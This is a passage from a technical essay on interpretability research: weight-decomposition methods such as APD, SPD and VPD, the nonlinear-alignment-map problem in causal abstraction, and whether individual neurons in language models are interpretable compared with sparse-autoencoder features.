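| The whole matrix | 1 | 1, of rank 2 | 14 |
| One per row | 2 | 2, of rank 1 | 16 |
| One per column | 5 | 1, of rank 1 | 9.3 |
| One per weight | 10 | 2, of rank 1 | 20.6 |

All four decompositions sum to W, so they are equally faithful, but the columns give the shortest description as long as features are rare. If two features are present, the columns take 18.6 bits and the whole matrix still takes 14.

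The researcher's choice of α also determines how finely the method divides the network. If α is zero, keeping the whole network as one component always scores best, because a single component needs no label. As α grows, merging rank-1 pieces becomes harder to justify, until no component has a rank above 1.

### The three losses and a decomposition that fools them

The number of active components and their ranks change in jumps, so APD minimizes smoother substitutes for them during training. Its faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.

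For the minimality loss, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on a given input, based on how quickly the output changes as the weights move in that component's direction. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates, runs the network using only their sum as its weights, and penalises any difference from the original output. In practice, it chooses the top components across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.

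The simplicity loss adds up |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of the active components, with p below 1. Singular values are the strengths of the perpendicular rank-1 pieces that make up a matrix. With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 has a loss of 1, while one with values 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 1.41. Minimising the loss therefore favours matrices with few rank-1 pieces.

A wrong decomposition can still satisfy all three. Braun and colleagues imagine a set of expert networks, each able to do one of the original network's tasks, though it may work quite differently from the original. A final component, equal to the original weights minus the experts' weights, makes the components sum exactly to the original weights. Each input then needs only one expert.

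Suppose a layer copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged, so its matrix is the identity matrix I. Each input points in one of three directions, v₁, v₂ or v₃, which are 120 degrees apart. The rank-1 matrix v₁v₁ᵀ copies any input along v₁ correctly, and v₂v₂ᵀ and v₃v₃ᵀ do the same for the other two directions. These matrices add up to 1.5I, so a fourth component, −0.5I, corrects the sum. Each input then needs only one rank-1 component, which looks better than the true description, a single rank-2 component.

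If the fourth component is unused, keeping it while removing the other components that the input doesn't need shouldn't change the output. But keeping it together with v₁v₁ᵀ halves the output for an input along v₁. Braun and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the output stay the same when any combination of the inactive components is removed, which Bushnaq and colleagues later called mechanistic faithfulness. APD doesn't test this directly. It relies on gradient estimates, which in this example, with k = 1, would select the matching component and miss the problem.

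### What APD recovered

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose parts they thought they knew. In the network with five features in two dimensions, the right components should be the columns of W, since the network needs a column only when its feature is present. Standard factorisations, such as singular value decomposition, return at most two components for a matrix of rank 2, so they can't find all five columns. APD found all five and also recovered the columns in a larger network with 40 features in 10 dimensions. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were 7% to 11% too short on average. Braun and colleagues suspect that the simplicity loss shrinks them, much as the L1 penalty shrinks the strengths in a sparse autoencoder.

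A harder test used a network that computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs but has only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD learned a component for each function. The researchers checked these components by repeatedly switching off half of them. The error rose only slightly when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, and much more when they switched those off too. However, some components also partly computed a second function. This happened more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, although APD still found components that spanned both layers.

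APD was hard to train. For the network with five features, the researchers had to change how they calculated the gradient estimates. They also built a network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions. APD separated the functions, but the published result is a cherry-picked run. Small changes to the training settings often gave very different results.

### Rank-1 pieces and random ablation

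*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces APD's approach to minimality and simplicity. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-1 subcomponents, so it doesn't need a simplicity loss. A matrix can have more subcomponents than its rank. Researchers can later group subcomponents that are always active together into larger components, which may span several layers.

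SPD also replaces the fixed number k with a learned causal importance, g, for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 1, the subcomponent must be kept in full for that input, and if g is 0, any amount of it should be removable. A tiny network predicts g from how strongly the incoming activations match the subcomponent's input direction. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, runs the network with the altered weights and penalises any change in the output.

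This loss has its own trivial solution, setting g to 1 for every subcomponent on every input. No subcomponent would then shrink, and the output would be right as long as the subcomponents summed to the original weights. SPD therefore adds a penalty, the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, that pushes g towards zero.

Random ablation also guards against the false decomposition of the identity matrix. If g is 0 for the three unneeded components, SPD includes random amounts of each, and most of these mixtures give the wrong output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by inserting an identity matrix into the middle of the toy networks. In the network with five features, SPD used only two of the 20 available subcomponents for that matrix, and both were needed on almost every input. APD failed on the same network.

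The table shows how well each method recovered the columns of W. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between a column and its best-matching component, and the length score is the component's length divided by the column's. Perfect recovery would give a score of 1 on both.

| Toy network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
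| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

Infinitely many pairs of rank-1 matrices add up to the identity matrix, just as infinitely many sets of axes span the same subspace. Only the sum is meaningful, so the component here is the whole matrix.

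The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions. Both split the matrix that feeds its neurons into 100 pieces, one for each function. APD also split the matrix that reads from the neurons into 100, but SPD found 50 pieces that were always active together, which count as one component of rank 50 in SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues think a poor choice of k made APD's result wrong, and SPD did reproduce the original calculation more closely.

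They also say that they did not know the correct answer for this matrix in advance, which weakens the claim that the method recovered known parts. SPD's answer also depends on the size of its penalty on g. When the penalty was too large, SPD split the matrix into roughly one piece for each function, and the reconstruction got worse. Its preferred answer is to keep the whole matrix as a single component. This trivial decomposition may be correct, but it doesn't show how the matrix serves 100 different functions.

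SPD worked on a three-layer version of the network, where APD had worked poorly, but results for the multilayer networks varied with the random seed.

### Are the toy models too easy?

Some of these tests are easy because each weight belongs to only one component. In the hand-built network, every neuron helps compute a single trigonometric function, so we could find the right components by grouping the neurons by function. In the networks that store features in superposition, every entry of W belongs to exactly one column. Success in these cases is only weak evidence that a method will work on language models, whose neurons often seem to serve several purposes.

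This objection applies less to the network with 100 functions, because its functions share neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution might depend less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, and they couldn't determine whether it did. The network may therefore be a poor model of what large networks do.

Both methods assume that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights, and the objection applies to this assumption too. Nonlinearities make it doubtful. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it outputs 0, but if we remove the weight on x₂, it outputs 1. We can't study the neuron's response to x₁ in isolation, because it depends on x₂.

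Braun and colleagues reply that the existing mathematical constructions of networks that compute in superposition satisfy the assumption. Each circuit in them has its own vector of weights, the vectors sum to the network's weights, and the nonlinearities filter out most of the interference. This makes the assumption plausible, but whether trained networks satisfy it is an empirical question.

### A small language model

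In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a successor to SPD to their four-layer language model. They call it adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) because it trains on the most damaging ablations an optimiser can find as well as random ones.

VPD adds a second penalty because a rank-1 subcomponent can still do more than one job. In some decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when the activations pointed strongly along its input direction and something unrelated when they pointed the opposite way. The new penalty for each subcomponent is roughly n log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of times it is needed in a batch of text. A subcomponent needed 8 times has a penalty of 25.4. Splitting it into two, each needed on a different 4 of those occasions, lowers the total to 18.6. The penalty therefore favors separating jobs that occur at different times.

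The researchers split the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings, into 38,912 subcomponents. Only 9,972 were ever needed to a meaningful degree, and an average token needed 205, or about 2% of those 9,972. If the matrices have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, an exact sum would require at least 24 × 768 = 18,432 rank-1 pieces. The subcomponents in use therefore can't account for all the weights, and the rest must lie in the unused subcomponents and the leftover component for each matrix. Removing this remainder raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, so it matters little to the model's behaviour.

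A more relevant test of minimality keeps only the subcomponents that each token supposedly needs. The loss then rises to 2.94, which the original model had reached with 12% of its training compute. The selected subcomponents preserve much of the model's behaviour but miss much of what it learned late in training. The decomposition does worse under a search for damaging ablations. After 160 steps, the KL divergence is 25.3, more than a third of the 67.2 that the researchers got by setting all the weight matrices to zero.

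Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured the rise in loss. At the same sparsity, the loss rose less with VPD, whether they counted active components per weight matrix, active components per MLP or the number of weights. However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to preserve each layer's activations. When they trained both methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, although it depended less on the training objective.

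Nobody knows the correct parts of a language model, so its subcomponents can't be checked against them the way components were compared with the columns of W, and the evidence is indirect. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder entries and less prone to feature splitting. In attention layers, some spanned several heads and still did recognisable jobs. The researchers also used their understanding of a few subcomponents to edit the weights that help the model predict emoticons, and the edit had the effect they expected. This single example suggests that those subcomponents play the roles assigned to them.

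### Dividing a classifier by class

A decomposition that must sum to the original weights can't contain several full copies of the network unless another component cancels the extra ones. Methods that let components share weights lack this safeguard, so they need an explicit rule against copies. Lee and colleagues add one in their work on classifiers.

The method makes one component for each class. Each component starts as a complete copy of the classifier and scores its own class against the strongest alternative. The prediction is the class whose component gives the highest score. At this point the decomposition is perfectly faithful but trivial. The method then learns a mask for each component that removes half of its units (neurons or channels) and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

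Faithfulness here means keeping the classifier's decisions. Lee and colleagues concentrate on the inputs where the classifier's two highest scores are closest, because small changes are most likely to alter those decisions. They take the closest 20% and measure disagreement, the share of these inputs on which the divided classifier chooses a different class from the original. Separation depends on the overlap between two components,

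overlap = (units in both components) / (units in at least one),

which is 1 for identical components and 0 for components with nothing in common. To pass, a decomposition needs a disagreement of at most 0.1 after an allowance for sampling error, an overlap of at most 0.5 for every pair, and components that each leave out at least 30% of the network.

The table shows results for a small version of BERT, an early language model, on DBPedia-14, a classification task with 14 classes. Wanda is an existing method that removes weights according to their size and the activations they receive. The mutual-information method keeps the units whose activations are most informative about the class.

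| Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, removing single weights | 0.0097 | 0.9940 |
| Wanda, removing whole neurons | 0.3795 | 0.9885 |
| Mutual information, removing whole neurons | 0.3491 | 0.8668 |
| Learned masks, starting from the largest weights | 0.1272 | 0.9223 |
| Learned masks, starting from equal values | 0.0521 | 0.3629 |

Wanda had by far the lowest disagreement when it removed single weights, so we would choose it if we cared only about faithfulness. But its two most similar components, which each keep half the network, had an overlap of 0.9940, meaning they share about 99.7% of their contents. Wanda found nearly the same smaller network for different classes, which is useful for compression but doesn't divide the classifier into parts.

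Only the learned masks that started from equal values passed. Their average disagreement, including the allowance for sampling error, was 0.0636, well under 0.1. Disagreement varied widely between classes, however, ranging from 0.0165 to 0.5072 for individual components. The final comparison between components corrected many of the errors.

The overlap limit rules out near-copies among the components, but it doesn't show that each class uses its own part of the network. Two random halves of a network share about a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, so their overlap is about 0.33. The largest overlap between the learned components was 0.36, only slightly more than chance. With 14 components that each keep half the units, an average unit belongs to seven of them. The low disagreement is better evidence that the masks selected useful units.

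The same method failed on AG News, a four-class task, where the components were well separated (0.3950) but disagreement was 0.2125. Lee and colleagues suggest that with fewer classes each component must cover a wider range of inputs, but they note that the two tasks also differ in other ways.

They also tested two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Neither passed in any configuration. Removing whole units separated the components but changed too many decisions, more for ResNet than for DeiT. Removing single weights could preserve the decisions, but the components then overlapped almost completely.

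Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers keep the information about each class in separate places, whereas vision models spread it across shared features. The evidence for this general difference is weak, since BERT passed on only one of its two tasks and both vision models were tested on the same set of photographs. Whether a model passes also depends on thresholds the researchers chose. With a disagreement limit of 0.25 instead of 0.1, BERT would have passed on AG News too.

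## Matching an untrained language model to an algorithm

Every re-mixing in the earlier sections was linear, so each new component was a weighted sum of old ones. Researchers can also re-mix activations with an invertible nonlinear function. This matters most when they want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, because a flexible enough function can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved a version of this in 2025 and also matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a task those models couldn't do.

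### Swapping values between two runs

Interchange interventions come from a theory called causal abstraction. According to this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing a value inside the network affects the answer in the same way as changing the matching variable in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a hand-built network for the earlier task of checking whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal. Its first layer has four neurons:

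ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The first two neurons are both zero if the first pair is equal, and one of them is positive otherwise. So they represent the algorithm's first variable, and the other two represent its second. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the neurons are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the network answers "false". If we copy the first two neurons from a run on (1, 1, 0, 1), we get (0, 0, 0, 0), and the network answers "true". The algorithm also answers "true" if we change its first variable from "unequal" to "equal".

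Neurons in trained networks rarely match an algorithm's variables this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that no set of neurons matched the variables in a network trained on this task, but that rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal them. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to each variable. To swap a variable, they apply φ to the activations from both runs, copy that variable's coordinates from the second run to the first, apply φ⁻¹ and run the later layers. Distributed alignment search trains φ to make the network and the algorithm agree after as many swaps as possible. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two agree, on other examples.

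If nobody swaps anything, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network behaves as before, whether or not φ is linear. Matching an algorithm is a further requirement, which a linear map can easily fail. With a linear map, a swap turns the first run's activations h into

h + P(h′ − h),

where h′ is the second run's activations and P is a fixed matrix that keeps only part of the difference. The same P applies to every pair of inputs, so the experimenter can't adjust the result for each pair separately. A nonlinear map can.

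### Why an unrestricted map always fits

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer is reachable, meaning that some activation vector makes the later layers give that answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a coordinate, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
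- The network already gives the right answer to every input.

If these assumptions hold, then for any algorithm that solves the task, some alignment map gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail because some language models can't produce every token in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare in practice.

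The proof turns the map into a lookup table. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one for the algorithm's variable and one spare. The map gives every input a code that differs from every other input's code in both coordinates. For example, input u might get (0.1, 0.1) and input v (0.2, 0.2). Either coordinate alone then identifies the input, so the first coordinate also determines the variable's value.

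Copying the first coordinate from v to u gives (0.2, 0.1). No ordinary input has this code, so we are free to choose which activation vector it stands for. The code identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. We define φ⁻¹(0.2, 0.1) as an activation vector that makes the network give that answer. Such a vector exists because every answer is reachable. Very small changes to a vector don't change the network's answer, so there are enough suitable vectors to give each mixed code its own, which keeps the map invertible.

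The map therefore contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to output them. With 1,000 inputs and one variable, the map has 999,000 mixed codes to place. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also mentions the trivial solution of taking the network itself as the algorithm. This solution has the simplest possible map but a very complicated algorithm. In the theorem, the algorithm can be short because the complexity is in the map.

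Philosophers had a similar debate decades earlier. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that some accounts of physical computation were so loose that saying a system runs a given computation became trivial. A common reply was that the system's causal structure must match the computation's. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it applies even when the causal structure matches.

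### Results on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. To find out what happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map allows only sets of neurons, the linear maps are orthogonal matrices, and the nonlinear maps are reversible neural networks that become more flexible with more layers.

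They first trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the separate equalities were no longer easy to manipulate there. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. The most flexible map also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

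The language model experiment used the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, in which the model completes text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the algorithm answers with the other person. If we copy the variable's value from a text in which the first person is the giver, the answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi".

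The researchers tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, swapping half the coordinates of the middle layer. Only the two largest models learned the task, but with a nonlinear map, all four matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy before any training. The two smallest scored lower after training, perhaps because their activations had become too similar for the map to separate easily.

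The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. So we may learn more about a network from the simplest map that works than from whether any map works.

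No map, even a nonlinear one, scored much above 50% on another algorithm for the task with two pairs, which stores a copy of the first object. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 examples fitted them with over 99% accuracy, but when trained on 1.28 million, it scored below 55% even on its training examples. The map could memorise a small set of swaps but was too small to hold the lookup table in the proof.

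The most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task was to decide whether

(A and B) or (B and C)

is true, where A, B and C each state that two objects are equal. One algorithm works out the two expressions in brackets and combines them. The other works out "A or C" and then combines it with B. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then tested both algorithms on each network.

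| Network trained to use | Map | Accuracy for its own algorithm | Accuracy for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first algorithm | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| The first algorithm | Nonlinear | about 100% | nearly as high |
| The second algorithm | Linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| The second algorithm | Nonlinear | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, and nonlinear maps barely distinguished the two.

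### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers face a dilemma. A high score is hard to get by accident with a linear map, but using one assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and the test may miss any that it doesn't. Allowing any map removes that assumption, but then every algorithm passes.

The dilemma matters only if networks store variables nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that were trained to repeat sequences and that represent a symbol's identity by the direction of a vector and its position by the vector's order of magnitude. But in 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored nonlinearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, though researchers may have found no nonlinear examples partly because they seldom use other maps.

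One response is to run the same test on an untrained network and count only the difference in scores, as Heap and colleagues recommend for sparse autoencoders. The eight-layer map would then get no credit, because it scored as well before training as after it. However, the comparison can't show which of two algorithms a trained network uses. In the experiment with A, B and C, nonlinear maps often scored above 80% on untrained networks and close to 100% on trained ones, so even the wrong algorithm's score would have risen with training.

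A second response is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. In the main language-model experiment, the new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer match the untrained 410-million-parameter model to the algorithm, even with complex maps. The trained model still scored 100% with a nonlinear map and reasonably well with a linear one.

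This is the best evidence that generalisation can separate real matches from spurious ones, but it comes from one task and one model. How much the test inputs differ from the training inputs also matters. The small networks were tested on new inputs drawn at random from the same range as the training inputs, and nonlinear maps still matched the networks to the wrong algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction on similar grounds. They accept that every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense if the maps are unrestricted, because the map lets us control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

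They give the example of a circuit for the task with two pairs that computes whether the first pair is equal and, separately, the final answer. We can work out whether the second pair is equal by comparing these two values, so an invertible redescription matches the circuit to the usual algorithm. But no part of the circuit computes the second equality, and many people would hesitate to say that it uses this algorithm.

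Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the usual algorithm, we would expect the child to handle pairs of arrows too. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behaviour on variants of a task where other methods could fail.

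The same standard could justify a nonlinear map if it predicted new cases better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains from nonlinear methods in a competition based on the MIB benchmark. The benchmark's private test for the task about givers and receivers uses unseen names and objects. But only one team entered that part of the competition.

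A third response is to limit the map's complexity, but it is unclear where to set the limit. Researchers had already failed to settle this question for the probes that read concepts from activations. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a suitable family of probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates. If we apply a linear transformation to the activations and shift them by a constant, the family should still contain an equivalent probe.

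Linear probes pass this test, and so do polynomials up to any fixed degree. Probes that may read only one neuron fail it. But the family of all continuous functions also passes, so researchers would still have to choose a maximum degree or some other limit. The test also treats every basis alike, which would be a disadvantage if the neurons are special.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) studies which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve a match between a network and an algorithm. This could help researchers avoid spoiling a correct match, but the theory assumes the original match, so it can't show that the match was genuine.

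### Linear maps can also mislead

Even the strictest of these limits may not be enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce spurious matches. Its example is a hypothetical language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", with an added neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output.

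Suppose this neuron's value is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the value along the direction that controls the verb is −0.5 for "is" and 0.5 for "are". "The man next to the counter" then has the values (−1, −0.5), and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −0.5). A linear map can use the direction halfway between the two axes as a component. Copying this component from the woman's sentence to the man's adds (1, 1), giving (0, 0.5), and the model continues with "are". This makes it look as if the model uses the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural.

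Testing on new sentences would not reveal the mistake, because the extra neuron would respond correctly to new subjects too. In this example, two other tests easily reveal it. Without a swap, the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", so it doesn't follow the supposed rule. Copying the gender neuron alone also has no effect.

Real models are harder to check because few directions in them are completely inert. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found spurious features of this kind in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. By definition, a parasite feature's two directions must be causally independent, but the paper acknowledges that causal independence is hard to define exactly in a deep network.

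## The neurons of language models compared with learned features

A language model's neurons reproduce it perfectly, so we have to judge them by the added constraints, which are whether people can describe what each neuron does and whether a few neurons at a time are enough. For several years most researchers thought that neurons did badly on both and that learned features did much better. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find better results for neurons, but some of them test residual-stream coordinates instead, and others leave out a neuron's weaker activations.

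### Why learned features seemed better

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues argued that the neuron is the network's most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. They scored the neurons of their small one-layer model for interpretability on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, which according to Cammarata meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

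Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) soon automated this kind of rating in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They showed a language model text that activated a neuron and asked it for a short description. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text, and the score measured how well the predictions tracked the real activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

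*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports the best-known comparison in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at a middle layer and found that the learned features did not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features sampled from a dictionary of a million, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Automated descriptions also predicted the activations of 100 random features significantly better than those of 100 random MLP neurons. When the researchers read examples themselves, they found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

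An SAE has one advantage over neurons that has little to do with its directions. Its encoder usually subtracts an amount from each strength and then applies a ReLU, so an entry is zero unless its direction is strongly present. Neurons have no such filter, and their weak activations may be mostly noise. The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports that, with the subtraction removed, the learned features still got significantly better description scores than either neurons or random directions, so the filter can't account for the whole difference. Principal components did worse than the learned features. About the first 30 of 2,048 were highly interpretable, but the rest were not noticeably better than neurons.

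All these scores depend on descriptions, but the MIB benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that doesn't. The experimenter names a variable in an algorithm, each method has to find where the model stores it, and the benchmark scores the result using interchange interventions. SAE features did no better on this test than the untransformed coordinates of the activations. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to match the variable, did better than both.

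That is a poor result for SAEs but weak evidence about neurons, because what Mueller and colleagues call neurons in this comparison were untransformed coordinates of the residual stream. The best-performing directions also had an advantage over the SAEs, since they were trained on the variable in question, whereas an SAE has to work for every task.

Matching an SAE may be a low standard. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. If SAEs do this badly on language models too, neurons could match them and still be poor components.

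### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by the size of the circuit each needs for a task. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and the earlier task of choosing between "is" and "are". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to find the circuit and 40 more to test it.

To choose the neurons, they gave each one an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the model's preference for the right verb. The score is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, multiplied by how steeply the preference rises with that activation. For example, if a neuron's activation is 3 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and the slope is 0.2, its score is 0.4. The circuit consists of the k neurons with the highest scores.

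The researchers then fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average value and measured faithfulness, the share of the preference that survives. They also ran the reverse test, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the others alone, and called the surviving share completeness. This differs from the measure of the same name that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, because nothing outside it should contribute to the preference.

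Two changes made the neurons perform as well as SAEs. The larger was to use actual neurons instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which earlier comparisons had used. Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates.

The other change was a better estimate of the slope. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. It needs many passes through the network and tends to be noisy in deep models. With this method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which treats part of each nonlinearity as a constant. Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, so using it would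 credit the input with 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, more than the whole output. RelP holds σ(x) at 0.88 and credits the input with exactly 1.76. Applying this rule throughout the model, with a similar one for multiplications, keeps the total score the same from layer to layer.

With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and roughly 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. SAE circuits of similar size did about as well, even though they could include the SAE's error term. The neurons need no error term because they leave nothing out. They also did well when the researchers used single sentences instead of pairs, which matters because few real behaviours come with a clear contrasting pair.

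So the identity decomposition can satisfy a limit on size, at least for this task. But the 200 neurons don't perform the task alone, because the other neurons still supplied their average values and the attention blocks kept running. The sentences are also very simple, and the measure covers only the choice between two verb forms. Even if few neurons are needed, each one may still be hard to understand.

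Arora and colleagues traced the neurons a model uses to answer questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which it presumably answers by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The circuit contained 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 whose automated descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". An earlier study, which used a learned dictionary on a different model, had found the same six categories. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Strengthening or weakening any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

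One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and changing its activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. This is good evidence about that neuron, but the wider result depends more on the researchers' judgement, because they chose fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons, partly because those neurons had clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

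### How much of a model runs on its strongest activations

In November 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire tested neurons on general text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Each of the model's layers has many small MLPs, called experts, a router that sends each token to a few of them, and a shared expert that processes every token. When the researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts chosen by the router, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

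The follow-up study *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that this means keeping the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token. The result resembles a TopK SAE whose dictionary is the model's own neurons. It also takes only about an eighth as many bits to send. At 8 bits per activation, including the sign, sending all 4,096 takes 32,768 bits, while sending 320 takes about 1,600 bits to identify the neurons and 2,560 for their values.

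However, the neurons are perfectly faithful only if we keep all their activations. This shorter description drops the weak ones, so it is an approximation, like any SAE, and no longer the identity decomposition. We could make it exact again by keeping the weak activations as a remainder, but the remainder would be unexplained, like an SAE's error term.

It is also debatable whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small. In the small model of Bushnaq and colleagues, slight rises in loss were equivalent to losing much of the training compute. Qwen's model is much larger, so the comparison may not carry over, but a 2.9% rise could mean that the model has lost abilities that took a lot of training to acquire.

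Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. To see what a neuron does at those moments, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

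AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested these in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token. Putting the simulated activations in place of the real ones undid 73% of the damage that switching the neuron off had caused, counting only damage that it was possible to undo.
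- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% accuracy is not very impressive, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A judge with this accuracy is also hard to use when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 30 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of passages of each kind. It will correctly flag about 28 of the 30 but also wrongly flag about 48 of the other 970, so the neuron won't fire in most of the passages it flags.

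The simulation is a better test because the description has to be accurate enough for the rest of the network to run on it. A vague description might match the right passages but give the wrong activation strengths, so later layers would receive the wrong input. But the 73% applies to strong activations, where the neurons are easiest to describe.

### Would random directions do as well?

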